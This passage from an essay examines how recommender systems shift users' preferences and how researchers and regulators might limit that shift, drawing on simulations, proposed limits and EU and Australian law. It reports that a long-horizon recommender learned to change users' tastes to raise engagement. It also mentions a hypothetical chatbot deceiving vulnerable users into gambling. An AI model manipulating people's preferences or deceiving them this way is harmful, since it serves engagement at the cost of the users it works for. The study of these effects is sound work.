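|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system produced the most engagement (first column), but it changed users' tastes so much that its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by their original tastes. The penalised long-horizon system had the highest total. The myopic system's total was 40% lower than that, and the ordinary long-horizon system's was 35% lower than the myopic system's.

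The penalised system's total is high partly because it was trained to maximise that total. The loss of engagement is more informative. The penalty cut the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight. For comparison, two months of improvements to Netflix's recommender raised viewing by 0.37%. The loss on a real platform could be much smaller, because the simulation made changing users' preferences an unusually effective way to raise engagement.

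The researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the learned forecasts, as a company would have to. The penalised one still did well, with a true total of 15.52. But the forecast total for the unpenalised one, the worst system, was 7.17, more than double its true total of 3.36. The forecasts still ranked the systems in the right order, so a company could use them to choose between two recommenders. It would be riskier to set a pass mark and release any recommender that reached it.

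All of this depends on a choice model that the developer has to assume. The estimates held up well when Carroll and colleagues tested a slightly wrong model, but real clicks could cause more serious errors. If the model treats every choice as a sign of preference, the estimates will overstate how much the party guest who eats potato chips likes them.

### Compared with what?

Using a person's initial tastes as the baseline penalises every change, including those that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second baseline, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, this baseline would be the tastes she would develop if she knew about everything on offer and could choose freely. Since nobody can observe those, they instead use the tastes she would develop if the system recommended items at random.

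Random recommendations also change people's tastes. In the clip viewer's model, each video moves her towards its own kind, so a random feed gradually pulls her weight on clips towards the share of clips in the catalogue. If that share is half and she starts at 0.82, she would be at about 0.61 on average after twenty random videos. Measured against a random feed, a recommender that left her tastes unchanged would therefore count as having shifted them. If nine-tenths of the catalogue were clips, the random feed would pull everyone towards 0.90, and a company could make a clip-heavy feed look natural by stocking more clips.

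Since no baseline is neutral, Carroll and colleagues give their two baselines and current engagement equal weight, which they describe as hedging. They also treat a large distance from the baselines as a reason to investigate a recommender, and accept that the method will flag some harmless ones. That is a sensible use of an arbitrary baseline, but it would be much harder to justify fining a company because its users' preferences had drifted from those a random feed would have produced.

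### Five limits on preference change

In the penalised system, enough extra engagement can outweigh a larger shift. Kanwal and Tran would prevent that trade by first ruling out every system that breaks certain limits, then choosing whichever of the rest seems likely to do most for the person's well-being. They would limit inner conflict, later regret and the size of the shift in her preferences, and require that factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow, on average. The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

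The limit on factual errors would treat Bob and Diana differently, since only Bob would come to believe something false. It would not help the clip viewer, whose tastes changed without any such error. For her, the relevant limit is the one on the size of the shift, which Kanwal and Tran call bounded influence and write as a formula:

gap at step *t* = d(average θₜ under the system, average θₜ under the baseline)

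θ is the person's preferences, and *d* is a measure of distance. The gaps at all the steps must add up to no more than a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a cap, δ. If the clip viewer's baseline is an even mix of videos, which would keep her at 0.50, her fourteenth clip would take her past a cap of 0.25.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits the total distance they move. A system could move someone by 0.24 overnight or over a year and satisfy the cap either way. To limit speed, they would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

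The budget also counts a single change repeatedly. If a woman learns to like opera, moving 0.2 from her baseline, and stays there, every later step adds another 0.2. She would use up a budget of 10 in 50 steps even though her preferences had not changed again.

Averages can also hide a large influence. A feed that is equally likely to leave the viewer at 0.9 or 0.1 has an average of 0.50, the same as the even mix, so the gap is zero even though the feed is certain to change her a great deal. Comparing the full range of outcomes would detect this influence.

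To apply the limit, a company would need to measure preferences it can't observe. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation, such as when offered the same two videos. The company would also have to know what the same person would have chosen under the baseline. Randomly assigning some users to the baseline would show the average difference between groups, but not how much any one person's preferences had changed.

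Someone would then have to decide how much influence is too much, and compared with what. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor, since teaching is supposed to change people. They acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works badly for someone already on a path that includes addiction or violence, because the limit could stop a system from helping. They have not tested the proposal or specified the budget, the cap or the distance measure. They suggest stricter requirements for systems that persist, personalise or influence people heavily, which would put an AI companion under tighter limits than a shop's list of bestsellers.

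### Recommending only when it is likely to help

A recommender could also influence people less by making fewer recommendations. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, tested this with leisure trips, where a bad suggestion costs time and petrol that nobody can get back. They define the net utility of an outing as its benefit minus the cost of travel, and propose two tests that a system could apply before suggesting one:

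probability that net utility is at least zero ≥ α

expected regret ≤ ε

Regret is how much worse the suggested outing is than the best one available. A trip to a decent restaurant across town could pass the first test but fail the second if there is a better café around the corner. If no outing passes, the system makes no suggestion and people choose for themselves.

The simulation had 250 travellers with different personalities and ways of making decisions. The recommenders learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 simulated days, and the researchers compared the results on day 60.

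| Recommender | Average net utility | Trips not worth the cost | Occasions with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| First test, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% |
| Regret test | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of travellers | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% |

The ordinary recommender left 39.7% of travellers worse off than their own choices would have, almost as many as it helped. The regret test reduced that to 31.3% and closed about half the gap in net utility between the ordinary recommender and one with perfect knowledge.

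Making the test stricter helps only up to a point. Suppose the outings people choose for themselves are worth 1 on average, and a system that always makes a suggestion achieves 2. A test that lets through half the suggestions, worth 4 each on average, raises the overall average to 2.5. If a stricter test lets through only a tenth of them, worth 6 each, the average falls to 1.5, because people usually choose for themselves. In the simulation, the system made no suggestions once α reached 0.9.

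These tests judge each outing by what the traveller wants now, so they don't prevent drift. The woman who asks an assistant where to eat could get a suggestion that passes the tests every week and still end up wanting only one restaurant. Abstaining could slow the drift. In the earlier calculation with a push of 0.005, an AI that abstained at random on 45% of occasions would need about 44,000 steps for its push to match the random changes, instead of 13,300.

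A test aimed at drift could require a suggestion to suit both the person's current tastes and her tastes a year ago. An assistant would pass more easily than a feed because it can list several restaurants without picking one.

### Shorter horizons, surveys and user controls

Simpler measures don't require preference forecasts. Training a system on users' immediate responses removes the direct reward for changing them over time. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, however, a system trained this way still drew users towards the same tastes as the long-horizon system, though less strongly, and produced 24% less engagement. The penalised long-horizon system lost slightly more engagement but stayed much closer to both baselines, so it looks better if a company can make the forecasts. Context swapping, which moves systems between groups of users, can also weaken the incentive but works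 poorly when the groups differ.

Companies can also train recommendation systems on survey answers, which should help when people click on things they would rather not see. Surveys are less useful against drift, because new answers reflect people's changed tastes, and relying on old answers can lock people into their earlier tastes. Ranking by outside standards, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, avoids these problems but requires someone to choose the standards.

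User controls leave the decision to the person, but only if the controls work. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission concluded that the app's screen-time tools seem ineffective because people can easily dismiss them. Time limits did reduce use in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, where people could not lift them until the next day.

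TikTok's "not interested" button has a different weakness. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. A woman who watches a dieting video to the end and then presses the button may therefore get more dieting videos.

Many people would not use a stronger control. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. The rest may like what they get, but people whose tastes have already changed have less reason to switch recommendations off than they had at the start. Low demand for an off switch is therefore weak evidence that the feed has done them no harm.

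### What the law requires

Companies have the least reason to adopt the measures that reduce engagement most. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's desire for connection becomes engagement metrics for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. None of these numbers shows whether the user found any connection. Regulators can change these incentives, and several have begun to.

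The main law in the European Union is the Digital Services Act. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The act also requires them to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling.

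The European Commission's February finding against TikTok covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. On 10 July, the Commission raised the same features with Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Erkul Dayanç (2026) reports in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* that the Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations less driven by engagement.

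The action closest to addressing preference drift came on 6 November, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The Commission objects that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. It is concerned about videos on sadness, isolation and body image, which it says can damage mental health when people see them repeatedly. It suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly say they want, and test the algorithm regularly. The first change could reduce the influence of impulsive viewing, but neither of the first two would stop a feed from following tastes it had helped to create.

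The companies can respond to these preliminary findings before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the November statements "fundamentally inaccurate". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable.

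Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The developer need not have intended this, and the harm can build up over time, according to the act's preamble. The ban might cover a chatbot that learned to deceive vulnerable users into gambling. It would probably not cover the clip viewer's feed, which deceived nobody and may not have harmed her.

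Australia has gone furthest in giving users a choice of feed. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, a media release about draft legislation, promised that platforms would have to notify users and let them choose between a default feed of personalised recommendations and one with only posts from the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November 2026, but the choice of feed still depends on further regulations, according to Diario Popular's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a las plataformas digitales*. In early December, the newspaper reported that the bill was awaiting Royal Assent, the last formal step, and that its duties were due to begin 12 months later. Companies that break the law could face fines of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and users will be able to sue.

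Letting people choose at sign-up whether to receive recommendations could prevent some drift, because they can decide before any algorithm has influenced them. The same choice would probably do less for existing users, as the experiment on X suggests. An Australian who opts out after ten years will get a feed from accounts that the old recommendations helped her choose.

None of these laws treats a change in preferences as a harm in itself. The European rules deal with damage to health, compulsive use and distorted decisions, so a feed that changed what people wanted without causing any of these would be hard to challenge. Australia's law comes closest. According to Diario Popular, its protections for young people extend to content that simulates emotional intimacy and may encourage dependence on digital systems in place of human relationships. Such dependence resembles the stronger wish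 for AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found among adults after a month with a warm chatbot.

The Australian law also requires companies to assess risks in writing at least once a year and before major changes to a service, and to identify features that could lead to addictive behaviour. A regulator could ask companies to include in these assessments a forecast of how each change would affect users' tastes, along with the baseline they used and the results from users who did not get the change.
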